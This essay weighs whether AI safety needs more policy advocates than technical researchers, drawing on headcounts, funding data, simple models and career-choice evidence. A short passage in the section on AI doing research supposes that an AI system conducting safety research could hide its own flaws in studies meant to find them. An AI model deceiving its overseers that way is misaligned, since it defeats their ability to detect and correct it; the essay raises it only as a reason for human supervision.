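In the 2023 dialogue published by jacobjacob, Miles gave another reason for preferring technical work. He thought people pay too much attention to advocates and too little to inventors. He guessed that inventing reliable birth control has a bigger impact than campaigning for women's rights. He said people will give up fossil fuels when clean energy is cheaper, and arguments for veganism will "mysteriously" become more convincing when a meat substitute tastes the same and costs slightly less. He also half remembered reading that the movement to abolish slavery did best in places with maple syrup, where people had a cheap alternative to sugar grown by slaves.

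In his account, people readily believe whatever is convenient, and technology changes what is convenient. Activists still have to make the argument, but it often fails until doing the right thing requires little sacrifice.

Miles conceded that advocates had helped to win funding for research on clean energy and meat substitutes. They also mattered a great deal to his own best example, the contraceptive pill. The birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger encouraged the biologist Gregory Pincus to develop it, and another campaigner, Katharine McCormick, paid for most of the research. American regulators approved the pill in 1960, but using contraceptives remained a crime in Connecticut, even for married couples, until campaigners took the state to the Supreme Court and won in 1965. Solar power has a similar history. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical solar cell in 1954, but the cells were still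 expensive decades later. In 2000 Germany passed a law guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity, which created demand that helped manufacturers to expand and cut their costs.

Asking whether the inventors or the campaigners had more impact is not very helpful in such cases. Pincus, the biologist, and McCormick, who had the money, needed each other, so the credit cannot simply be divided between them. Research and advocacy sometimes depend on each other in the same way, and their effects then multiply rather than add.

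Holly Elmore, who took the other side in the dialogue, mostly shared Miles's view of history but did not think it settled the matter. Economists joke that nobody finds a $20 note on the ground because someone would already have picked it up, but she replied that people sometimes do find one. She thought the relevant question was whether advocates could gain time now, before anyone builds a system that nobody can control. Solar power shows why timing matters. Cheap panels arrived about sixty years after the first practical cell, whereas Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

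AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of the cheap solar panel. Birth control and cheap electricity give their users something they want. Some safety techniques do too, but no invention yet gives a company everything it would get from winning the AI race without the danger of racing. Until one does, some companies will have to give something up, and other people will have to persuade or compel them to do so.

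The events of 2026 partly support Miles. Technology did change what was politically possible, but by frightening the people who made it, which is not what he had in mind. Rivals who want to slow down together still have no reliable way to compare their progress, and inventors could help with that. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and hopes the industry can use it to set thresholds. Pachocki admits that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Finding a better measure would be technical work that could make an agreement considerably easier to reach.

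## Does the field have too few advocates?

If AI companies will hold back only when other people persuade or compel them, someone has to do that work. In 2025, the Center for AI Policy writer who multiplied the quality of policy ideas by the power behind them also counted the people working on each factor. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

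He sorted people by the job titles on public websites and LinkedIn, so a "policy analyst" counted as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He split managers and support staff by what their organisations did. He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most academics, people who recruit or raise money for the field, and anyone who wanted to leave decisions about AI to individual companies. He also left out the ten people at his own organisation, because most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund it and its staff would probably soon need other jobs.

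Outsiders can't easily check his judgements because he kept the list private, though he offered to show it to people with a good reason to ask. But other reasonable rules give similar answers.

| Rule | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add all ten people at his organisation as advocates, and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a forecasting group, as researchers | 224.5 | 65.75 | 3.4 |
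| Treat some of the researchers' time as advocacy | 180 | 65 | 2.8 |
| Add three British research groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

The third row is his own estimate. He assumes that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals. The last row probably overstates the amount of advocacy, because one of the British groups, Apollo Research, mainly tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, which is technical work.

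A bigger gap in his list is advocates from outside the movement. He listed organisations he had come across in three years of working in the field, so he would probably have missed a trade union or child-safety charity that occasionally lobbies on AI. His ratio applies to one community, and many more people may lobby for AI rules.

The tally also doesn't show how many people do technical work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff worldwide, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Most of the non-technical staff work in think tanks, universities and government offices. In one version of the underlying list, only 79 of them worked for organisations labelled as advocacy, or roughly one for every eight technical staff.

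These figures are rough. A researcher at a Berkeley centre replied that it had about 18 technical staff rather than the 10 listed, and someone at a Cambridge centre with 25 listed staff guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Errors of that size could change the ratio a lot but are unlikely to reverse it. Both groups are also tiny. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

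### Where the money goes

Money is easier to count than people, but harder to divide between research and advocacy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose giving totals about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is too high because some funders pass money to others on the list, and the largest item, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. Even so, the field has far more money than it had a year earlier.

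Nobody has published a split of this total between research and advocacy, but a few large grants give some idea. FAR.AI, a technical research group, reported that donors committed more than $30 million to it in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). That is more than nine times what MIRI set aside for outreach in 2026, though the commitments may cover several years. Coefficient Giving has granted more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, another technical group. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, called American policy advocacy an underfunded priority in 2025.

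Some rich donors do want to pay for efforts to restrain AI. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is putting $34 million into the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Manifund lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among his priorities. The imbalance between research and advocacy is probably real, but it may be smaller than when people began complaining about it.

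### Surveyors and carpenters

The writer from the Center for AI Policy argued that AI governance has too few advocates for its number of researchers, though a field can have three times as many researchers as advocates and still have the right number of each. He compared researchers to surveyors and advocates to carpenters. A crew of 1,000 can spare one person to survey the land full time, but if two friends are building houses, neither should spend the year surveying, because only one carpenter would be left to benefit.

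In his view, governance researchers are the surveyors. A paper changes a company's behaviour only if an advocate takes it to someone with power, and much research is even further from having that effect. An overview of AI risks may help someone criticise a policy, which may help someone else draft a better one, which may help an advocate win support for it. He thought that 10 or 20 per cent of the field should be drafting policies and most of the rest should be advocating.

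A small model shows how far the argument goes. Suppose there are A advocates and R researchers, and each researcher makes every advocate more effective by a fraction k. The total is then

A × (1 + kR).

Moving one person from advocacy to research gains kA and loses 1 + kR. If N people are available altogether, these balance when

R = (N − 1/k) / 2.

This is less than half of N however useful research is, which supports his claim that the supporting team should be the smaller one. With 258 people, roughly his total, and researchers who each add 1 per cent, the best split is 79 researchers and 179 advocates, which gives a total of 320, compared with 169 for the split he found. At that split, one more advocate adds about 3 units and one more researcher adds 0.56. A typical researcher would therefore add more by switching to advocacy, even if they were only a fifth as effective as a typical advocate.

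In the model, the hundredth advocate is as useful as the first, but that cannot stay true for long in practice. Congress has 535 members, so 56 advocates have nine or ten offices each to cover, as well as agencies and state governments. The writer thought they still had many people left to inform. In December 2024 he met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, and the following April a district office director asked him for materials explaining what a data centre was. Those meetings came before the events of 2026 put AI in the news, so politicians may now know more and be harder to impress.

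It also gives technical researchers little reason to move if companies would adopt their methods without a law.

### Underfunded even for sceptics

Moving technical researchers into advocacy needs a different justification, and *Plan 1 and Plan 2* supplies one. Plan 1 is to stop the race to superintelligence through international agreement and build it safely later. Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. According to the post, Plan 2 gets so much more money that even someone with more hope for it would probably do more good by giving the next dollar to Plan 1.

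The reasoning is sound if returns diminish. Suppose doubling Plan 2's budget would do three times as much good as doubling Plan 1's. If Plan 2 has twenty times the money, doubling its budget costs twenty times as much, so the next dollar does nearly seven times as much good in Plan 1. A reader of the post argued more generally that the choice should depend more on how neglected a plan is than on confidence in it.

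But the post gives no figures for either plan, and it warns that a lot of AI policy work does nothing for Plan 1. Returns may also increase at first. A campaign for a treaty could achieve almost nothing until it is large enough for governments to notice. If so, doubling a tiny budget would waste the money.

The calculation fails if stopping the race would do harm, and the post asked people who believed this to explain why. One reader suggested several reasons a reasonable person might believe it. A long pause could become less and less stable, or create a bureaucracy that made sensible work on AI harder. Governments might also refuse to pause until they saw a frightening demonstration, in which case it could be better to stay ahead and use the lead later.

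A 2026 post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, goes further. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Its premises are that companies with better AI improve it faster, that careful companies move more slowly than reckless ones, and that reckless companies are more dangerous. It also assumes that, unless laws require new safety measures, careful companies adopt them while reckless ones mostly don't. It concludes that each new measure holds back the careful companies and helps a reckless one take the lead.

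A hypothetical example shows when this would happen. Suppose a careful and a reckless company are equally likely to win the race, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if the careful one wins and 40 per cent if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 30 per cent. Researchers then find a method that halves the careful company's risk to 10 per cent, but the reckless company ignores it. If the method takes no extra time, the overall risk falls to 25 per cent. If it delays the careful company so much that the reckless one has a two-in-three chance of winning, the overall risk is back at 30 per cent, and any longer delay makes the research harmful.

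So a safety measure has to cause a very long delay before it does net harm. The post's author conceded that the premise about speed was perhaps the weakest, and that customers or investors might prefer safer companies. The post's example of caution hurting a company is the American government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products. Yet by September 2026, Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race.

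The reckless company may also adopt part of the method. If this lowers its risk from 40 per cent to 36, the overall risk is about 27 per cent even if that company wins two times out of three. Research can backfire, as it could in Katja Grace's game, but this requires both a high cost and almost no adoption by rivals, which is an unusual combination. The post itself only recommends spending more on lobbying, ideally without cutting research budgets.

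### Too many researchers in training?

The field's training programmes mostly prepare people for research. Clay (2025) argued in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* that this distorts the choices of young people, who aim for research because they see no other way into the field. It also distorts hiring for other jobs, because employers want staff who share their values, and completing a research fellowship makes this easier to show. Clay wrote this after six months of unsuccessful fellowship applications, which may have biased the argument but also provided some of the evidence.

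Later figures support the complaint. In April 2026 the organisers of two training programmes estimated that about 20 research fellowships would take 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while seven programmes for other roles would take about 300. That year's research fellows would outnumber the 600 existing technical jobs by more than three to one. Some people attend several fellowships and some study policy, so the real surplus is smaller. Still, many fellows will not find a research job at an AI safety organisation unless the field grows very quickly.

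The same organisers reported that a research vacancy typically attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract five or fewer, and sometimes none, out of hundreds of applications. But they were mostly describing vacancies for managers, recruiters, founders and chiefs of staff, so this doesn't show a shortage of lobbyists. A survey that Clay cites is more relevant. The 25 leaders in effective altruism who answered it thought policy expertise and media work were more neglected than research.

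A spring 2026 review of the evidence on hiring found little current information about policy jobs. Some unpublished data suggested a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both technology and policy. The review also found a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise beginners. This complicates the advice to move people from research to advocacy, because the researchers the field can spare are junior and lack the political experience that advocacy needs.

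### How more advocacy could do harm

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause in AI development would be bad whether it failed or succeeded. If too few countries joined, development would move elsewhere. Safety researchers would have no new systems to study during the pause, and she thought the theorists who worked before 2020 without general-purpose AI to test had achieved very little. When the pause ended, companies might advance unusually fast. If a worldwide pause succeeded, the government needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. She put the chance of that at 30 to 40 per cent, and the risk of existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1 or 2 per cent.

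Almost nobody who accepted those numbers would want a worldwide pause. But someone who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 50 per cent, and thinks permanent tyranny is about as bad as extinction, could accept her estimate of the risk of tyranny and still choose a pause that worked. The two would disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is, which they couldn't settle by arguing about politics.

One of her critics replied that campaigners wanted national rules leading to an international system, and that hardly anyone was asking for a temporary halt with nothing after it. The critic could think of few treaties that had backfired, though most achieve less than their drafters hope. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had mostly worked without creating a world government. When another reader claimed that nobody had effectively banned a powerful and profitable technology in the last 150 years, the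 critic gave human cloning and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as counterexamples. Neither was ever worth as much to its makers as AI is, so these cases are evidence that bans are possible, but not that a ban on AI is likely.

Belrose's argument also covers only the most ambitious advocacy. Neither a law to protect whistleblowers nor the 60- to 90-day wait that Dario Amodei wants from Congress would need a world government. At the opposite extreme, the writer from the Center for AI Policy thought almost any AI policy would be better than none. He had noticed that a mediocre bill tends to pass if it has a strong coalition and its subject is in the news that month, while an excellent bill without a strong coalition fails, so he favoured many decent bills over one perfect one. That is good advice for getting bills passed, but a mediocre law can be hard to repeal. People who are unsure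 which strict policy is right can start with measures that look useful on most views, and those measures need advocates too.

Raising the alarm about AI has backfired before. According to Transformer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned of the dangers of AI, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

Individual advocates can also do damage. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, hired the former television producer John Sherman as its director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the technology down. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house,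 and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. One man on a server that anyone can join is weak evidence that campaigning causes violence, and Transformer pointed out that decades of climate activism have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect.

Donors have still become more careful. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds says it does not want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI. That seems reasonable. If one recruit in twenty did as much harm as ten good ones do good, twenty recruits would do only as much net good as nine good ones. Screening out the bad one would then help more than doubling the number hired.

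### People, money or access?

The Center for AI Policy complicates the claim that the field has too few advocates. It lobbied Congress, but its ten staff were likely to move to other fields because it lacked funding. If all ten counted as advocates, they would make up about 15 per cent of those in the writer's tally. In 2025, at least, a researcher who wanted to become an advocate might not have found a paid job.

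Funders have much more money now, but they cannot easily spend it on politics. American tax law limits how much charities can spend on lobbying and heavily penalises private foundations that pay for it directly. When the Long-Term Future Fund, an early funder of AI safety, closed in August 2026, its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. The opposition has fewer such problems. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. Fifty more advocates could not match that sum in campaign donations, even if they visited many offices.

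Advocates also need access to policymakers, which people from within the field may struggle to get. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as one step to the right of the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". A researcher who leaves a laboratory to become a lobbyist may still have that reputation.

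### Must the advocates come from the community?

Grace's complaint about how safety researchers use the word "we" also applies to recruitment. People who ask how many researchers should become advocates assume that advocates come from among researchers, but the field could instead hire professional campaigners like the imaginary Eve.

Transformer argued for recruiting ordinary people. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, said that AI safety would never outmatch the industry's money and influence unless it allied with groups that have power of their own. Customers, workers, investors and voters can hurt a company in ways that an alignment paper can't. McCoy also expects those most directly affected by AI, such as graduates who can't find work or women humiliated by deepfakes, to fight hardest. Few of them belong to the AI safety community. In an earlier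 survey, 17 prominent AI safety experts named insularity and overly theoretical arguments among the community's biggest mistakes.

Sherman is a good test of this plan. He had decades of experience in television and knew nothing about AI until he read Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which led him to become a full-time advocate. Recruiting him this way took almost nothing away from research. He was also the advocate whom the Center for AI Safety had to let go. Outsiders can clearly be worth having, but they need some help with the subject because a careless sentence about it does unusual harm.

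Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects to a popular movement for a different reason. He fears that a movement built on concerns that draw crowds, such as opposing data centres or protecting children, would drop the risk of extinction as soon as it had to bargain. He also thinks the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and a vague public preference for regulation, and that a clumsy movement could ruin both. His worry has some basis, since extinction ranks last among the public's fears about AI. But for the same reason, a campaign about extinction alone would have few supporters. A coalition might pass laws that help with both extinction risk and its members' other concerns, such as audit and liability laws, but fail to win an international halt, which hardly any of its members joined to achieve.

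Hiring professionals avoids part of this difficulty, because a lobbyist can follow a brief. Several people who run AI safety organisations told interviewers in 2026 that a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field in weeks, but that professional judgement takes years to develop. One reader doubted this, saying that anyone who believed it had low standards. Many jobs require judging which of two AI policies matters more, and a newcomer will often get that wrong.

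The field may be turning useful people away. Its organisations hire mainly through personal connections, and several interviewees said that open advertisements rarely produced suitable candidates. A communications executive with more than twenty years' experience, who wanted to move into AI safety, said they had asked a careers adviser for introductions because there seemed to be no other way in. If organisations recruited more widely, they could fill some of the gap in advocacy before asking technical researchers to leave their projects.

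### When AI does the research

The counts so far leave out the part of research that AI systems already do. The organisers of the two training programmes thought AI might take over safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. Whether this makes an extra human researcher more or less valuable depends on how the AI is used.

In the surveyor model, AI can make each human researcher more productive, which raises k. If each one adds 5 per cent to every advocate's effectiveness instead of 1 per cent, the best number of researchers rises from 79 to 119. AI can also do research that needs no human at all. If it supplies as much as S researchers would, the best number of humans becomes

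(N − 1/k − S) / 2.

With k back at 1 per cent and S at 158, the answer is zero, and all 258 people should advocate.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how much work AI leaves for people. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of building and running experiments and 20 hours of choosing the question and checking the results. If AI takes over the 80 hours, one person can finish five projects in the 100 hours that one used to take. The field should then want more researchers if the extra projects are worth nearly as much as the first, and fewer if good questions or computing power run out. If AI takes over the other 20 hours too, another researcher adds almost nothing.

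Safety research has an extra reason to keep people for those last 20 hours, because the AI system doing the research may be the same kind of system it is meant to test. A model that hides its flaws could also hide them in a study of how to find them. So human supervisors should stay useful for longer in safety research than in fields where nobody suspects the AI of deceit.

But supervising takes experience. The spring 2026 review of hiring found that advances in AI were already shifting demand towards senior researchers. Automation therefore threatens beginners' work first, and the fellowships mostly produce beginners. Some of them might do better to learn advocacy, if someone experienced can teach them.

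AI can also write letters to Congress. Employers in AI safety have found that job applications now take so little effort to produce that a large number of them is no longer evidence of real interest. Congressional staff may come to treat letters the same way, and a visit in person would then count for more.

How soon AI automates safety research also matters. People have to do their research before then, which is a reason for capable researchers to keep doing research for now. But contacts in a legislature take years to build, so a future advocate who waits until the research is automated may build them too late to use them.

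## How can a person tell which work suits them?

Someone who accepts that the field needs more advocates still has to decide whether to become one. To apply the ratio rule, she must estimate her output in each kind of work and the marginal value of that work. She must also consider who would do the job if she turned it down. Suppose she would produce 5 units of advocacy a year and the next-best applicant would produce 4. Taking the job adds 1 unit, plus whatever the other applicant does instead. If nobody else has applied, it adds all 5.

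An employer can tell a person how strong the other applicants are, and surveys give a rough idea of which work is short of people. Psychologists have found that people judge their own ability rather badly, though they would expect to know it better than either of these.

### How well people rate themselves

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with test scores, grades or supervisors' verdicts. The average correlation was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. If abilities and ratings follow bell curves, then when two people rate themselves differently, the one with the higher self-rating is better about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if ratings were unrelated to ability.

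A newer meta-analysis, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), found almost the same correlation, 0.30, between 36,833 people's estimates of their own intelligence and their scores on intelligence tests. Imperfect tests explain only a little of the weakness. In the ten meta-analyses that reported both corrected and uncorrected correlations, correcting for measurement error raised the average from 0.27 to 0.35.

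People judge themselves better where they get clear feedback. The correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.63 for ability in a foreign language, 0.26 for skill at work and only 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's face whether they are lying. Someone who speaks French badly soon finds out, but people rarely learn whether the person they suspected of lying really was. Self-ratings were also more accurate for specific abilities than for general ones, and for simple tasks than for complex ones.

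Given this evidence, people probably know their aptitude for research better than their aptitude for advocacy. Future researchers have sat years of mathematics exams, and *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* found that people judge their numerical ability better than their verbal or spatial ability. Advocates need to know how to "read a room", as 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* puts it, and no exam tests that. But this difference is smaller than it looks, because original research is also a complex task that requires more than doing well in exams.

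The correlations do not show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. Iowa State University (2014), where Krizan worked, warned that people who overrate their abilities may pursue careers they are not qualified for. People who underrate themselves may never try a career in which they would have succeeded.

### Comparing two fields

Zell and Krizan measured whether people who rate themselves highly at something are better at it than others. Someone choosing between research and advocacy has a harder problem, because she must rate herself at both and the two errors can add up. Ben, one of the four invented people, produces 6 units of research or 4 of advocacy, a ratio of 1.5. If each of his estimates could be off by 30 per cent either way, he might calculate a ratio as low as 0.8 or as high as 2.8. Cat's true ratio is 1 and Ann's is 2, so Ben cannot tell which of them he resembles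 more.

If Ben modestly halves both estimates, the ratio stays at 1.5, so the error does no harm. He goes wrong when he underrates himself in only one field, which can easily happen if he compares himself with different people in each.

tlevin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, described how this happens among effective altruists (the EAs of the title). People who met many technical researchers concluded that their own comparative advantage must lie elsewhere, because so many others were "way smarter". Sometimes this only meant that the others knew concepts and vocabulary that a newcomer could learn in a couple of weeks. tlevin thought people preferred whatever they were already good at compared with those around them, mostly for the sake of status and self-esteem.

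The same habit can make someone overrate herself as an advocate. A fairly good speaker may be the best in a group of mathematicians but still worse than the professional campaigners who could take the same job.

### Trying the work

A person who cannot trust her own rating can try both kinds of work. In an appendix to tlevin's post, Aaron Scher suggested starting with at least six hours on eliciting latent knowledge, the open problem of how to get an AI system to report truthfully what it knows. Anyone who finds these hours among the worst of the week may not be suited to technical research. Those who enjoy them can go on to learn the basics, which takes between 20 and 150 hours, and then write a clear summary of someone else's research. tlevin had also heard people at MIRI suggest the bolder approach of writing down a solution to the whole alignment problem now and asking others why it fails.

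For advocacy, 80,000 Hours suggests writing about AI for a general audience or volunteering part-time with a campaign, for example by phoning voters or knocking on doors. It thinks a background in politics, public relations, journalism or lobbying helps, as do thick skin, patience with small gains and the ability to predict how an audience will react. Advocates told 80,000 Hours that some applicants overestimate how much expertise in AI they need. One expert preferred someone who would "meet 50 people in DC" to someone who would write 50 pages.

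These criteria rest on experts' advice, and nobody seems to have checked how well they predict success. Several also describe experience more than aptitude. A mathematician who has never worked in politics will fail most of the criteria, even if she would be good at political work after a year.

Short trials show whether someone likes the work and can do the simplest parts of it. They show much less about whether she would succeed, especially in advocacy, where results come late and depend on other people. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful AI models. The governor vetoed it seven months later, but much of the coalition behind it then worked on a milder bill, SB-53, which he signed in September 2025. A volunteer who had helped build that coalition and judged herself by the veto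 would have concluded too early that she was no good at advocacy.

A volunteer can learn more from intermediate results, such as whether an official agrees to a second meeting or, in research, whether anyone uses her summary. A bad first experience may only mean that she picked the wrong task. tlevin noted that some people dislike the problem Scher recommended but find other parts of alignment really interesting.

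A trial can also cause problems for other people. 80,000 Hours warns that one badly run meeting may make an office less willing to see other groups, so beginners should start with tasks where mistakes matter less, or go to meetings with someone experienced.

How long a trial should last depends partly on how much impact is lost by waiting. tlevin guessed that starting a policy career a year late would lose 10 to 20 per cent of its lifetime impact. In a comment, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated the loss at 6.6 per cent, assuming a 5 per cent chance each year that AI arrives and makes all later work pointless. On his estimate, a year of exploring is worthwhile if it leads to a path about 7 per cent better, which seems easy to achieve given how badly people judge themselves. But the loss grows with the annual chance that AI arrives. Someone who puts that chance at 20 per cent would lose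 at least a fifth of her impact by waiting a year, and would do better to spend her weekends on the trial.

Other people's opinions also help, if a person asks for the right kind. Zell and Krizan point out that people tend to take praise as a sign of ability, though the speaker may only want to please them. A decision in which the other person has something to lose, such as a job offer, is better evidence. tlevin applied this to his own move into policy, which he had made because it interested him, he wrote and spoke well, and he was an American citizen. He later thought these reasons did not justify skipping a try at technical research, but that a rapid promotion in a competitive policy job would have.

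Most judges also know only one of the two fields. A research supervisor can say how good a student's research is, but may never have seen her talk to an official. The student needs an opinion from someone in each field.

### The same person, a different answer

Even someone who knows exactly what she is good at can change her mind about what to do, as tlevin did. When he wrote his June 2022 post, he thought only 100 to 200 people were doing technical safety research full-time. He advised people early in their careers to start with the work that would do the most good if they turned out to be very good at it, and to rule it out only on strong evidence. He thought this was technical research for most of them. He argued that if technical research is more than ten times as valuable as policy work, adding 0.01 per cent to it does more good than adding 0.1 per cent to policy work.

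In May 2023 he added a note withdrawing this conclusion. He now thought most of the same people should work on AI governance, including policy and advocacy, unless they had exceptional research talent or were a very strong fit for something else. He stood by much of his reasoning, including the advice to start with the most important work, but he now considered governance more tractable and alignment research less so.

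His readers' abilities were the same in May as in the previous June, so only the cut-off had moved. Suppose the value of a unit of research falls from three units of advocacy to a third of a unit. The cut-off then rises from 1/3 to 3. Ann, Ben, Cat and Dev have ratios between 0.5 and 2, so all four should have done research before the change and should do advocacy after it. If people's estimates of the marginal values can change this much in eleven months, a small difference in aptitude matters very little.

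*Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes a similar change in 2025. After about three and a half years of alignment research, its author began moving to work on an international halt because there was "not enough time left" for the research to succeed.

Changing careers with every new estimate can be as harmful as changing them with every new staff shortage. A reader who began a doctorate on tlevin's advice would have barely finished her first year when he withdrew it. If she then moved to advocacy, her year of study would not be wasted, because, as 80,000 Hours notes, technical expertise makes an advocate more credible.

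### Motives that look like comparative advantage

Someone who says their comparative advantage is in research may simply not want to argue with strangers. Robert Miles was open about his distaste for political argument, but other people may not notice how much a similar feeling affects their estimates of where their advantage lies. Research also offers puzzles that many technical people would work on for fun, and AI companies usually pay researchers far more than campaign groups pay organisers.

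In a comment on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reader listed ten biases that could lead people to work on making superintelligence safe during a race when they should be trying to stop the race. They include wanting money, high status and "some measure of control" over the large forces at work, and not wanting to look weird in front of friends. The reader suspected that feeling important and in control mattered more than money. This fits the group-project feeling quite well, because an able pupil who writes the report herself controls how it turns out, while an advocate depends on what other people decide.

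The same reader warned against using the list to dismiss people, since some had followed the whole argument for why alignment is hard and sincerely did not believe it. The reader also thought that in some conversations one side correctly detected wishful thinking, and the other correctly denied that it affected the point under discussion, because the wishful thinking was about something else.

These motives can also draw people into advocacy. Some like attention or belonging to a movement, and someone rejected from several research fellowships may find it comforting to decide that she was always meant to be a campaigner. To check for this, she can imagine that both jobs paid the same and that her friends admired them equally. If her preference disappears, it had little to do with what she is good at.

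If someone prefers research because she hates conflict, that preference is evidence about where she would do well. 80,000 Hours is right to include temperament among its criteria, because advocates face hostility and sometimes intimidation, and officials can often tell when a visitor doesn't want to be there. People also leave jobs they hate. An advocate who produces 5 units a year and quits after two years produces 10 units, while someone who produces 3 units of research a year for five years produces 15.

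This evidence is more useful when it is specific. tlevin thought "I'm a people person" was a bad reason to avoid research, but that having hated a long project because it offered little feedback was a much better one. Similarly, disliking arguments is a good reason not to lobby or organise protests, but it doesn't rule out all advocacy work, because advocacy groups also employ lawyers to draft bills and writers to turn research into two-page summaries. Almost everyone feels awkward at first, so someone who has been to only one meeting with an official cannot yet tell whether they dislike the work or are just inexperienced.

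Two people with similar temperaments gave opposite answers to this question in the discussion under da Rui and Fournes's post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. One was a volunteer with PauseAI's Australian branch who works in IT automation. They spent about six hours writing their first email to a politician and called their performance at the first meeting "woeful". The politician's aide said that AI policy was not the politician's department and that no constituent had ever raised it. The volunteer left demoralised and still felt unsuited to advocacy, "both temperamentally and skill-wise", but kept doing it because so few other people were.

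The other was a technical safety researcher who wanted PauseAI to talk more about extinction. The researcher apologised for only suggesting this, saying they did not mix well with most people and would stay with their research.

Both choices can be right. The researcher already has a scarce skill and would give it up to do something they expect to do badly. The volunteer gives up some spare time, and apparently no safety research. Their temperaments count equally against advocacy, but the researcher would lose much more by switching.

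### Waiting for someone better suited

Many people who could do what the volunteer did are waiting for someone with more charm or better contacts. Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of waiting as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of N people gains U if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses K, which is smaller than U.

Someone who acts gets U − K, whatever the others do. Someone who waits gets U, unless all N − 1 others wait too, in which case she gets nothing. If each of the others waits with probability q, waiting is worth U × (1 − qᴺ⁻¹) on average. Suppose the players are all alike and cannot talk. They can't all be certain to act, because then each would do better to wait, and they can't all be certain to wait, because then each would do better to act. The only stable pattern in which they all behave alike is one where acting and waiting are worth the same:

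U − K = U × (1 − qᴺ⁻¹), so qᴺ⁻¹ = K/U.

Suppose the burden of acting (K) is a tenth of the benefit (U). With two people, each has a probability (q) of 0.1 of not acting, so each acts with probability 0.90, and the chance that neither does is 0.1², or 1 per cent. With ten people, q is the ninth root of 0.1, about 0.77, so each acts with probability 0.23, and the chance that nobody does is 7.7 per cent.

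| People | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts | Average number who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | 2.3 |

In the larger groups, an average of more than two people do a job that needs only one, yet in a group of ten, nobody does it about one time in thirteen. If the ten people agreed in advance who would act, the job would always get done, and only one person would have to do it.

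Even unselfish people who share a goal can leave a job undone if each assumes that another will do it. If all ten care only about the total good they do, and each must give up some research to act, then each should act when the benefit, multiplied by the chance that nobody else acts, is greater than the value of the lost research. This leads to the same equation and the same 7.7 per cent.

The equation also gives a rule for anyone who is waiting for somebody else to act. If the benefit is ten times the cost, she should act unless she is more than 90 per cent sure that somebody else will. If she would achieve only 40 per cent of the benefit, she should still act unless she is more than 75 per cent sure. The rule assumes that a poor attempt does no harm, but a poor meeting with an official sometimes can. Still, if an aide says that no constituent has ever mentioned AI, that is fairly strong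 evidence that nobody better is about to do so.

A PauseAI volunteer who teaches mathematics in Australia reasoned similarly. The teacher had no political connections and thought that fifty people close to politicians would do far better, but as far as the teacher could tell, those people were not talking to politicians about the risk from AI.

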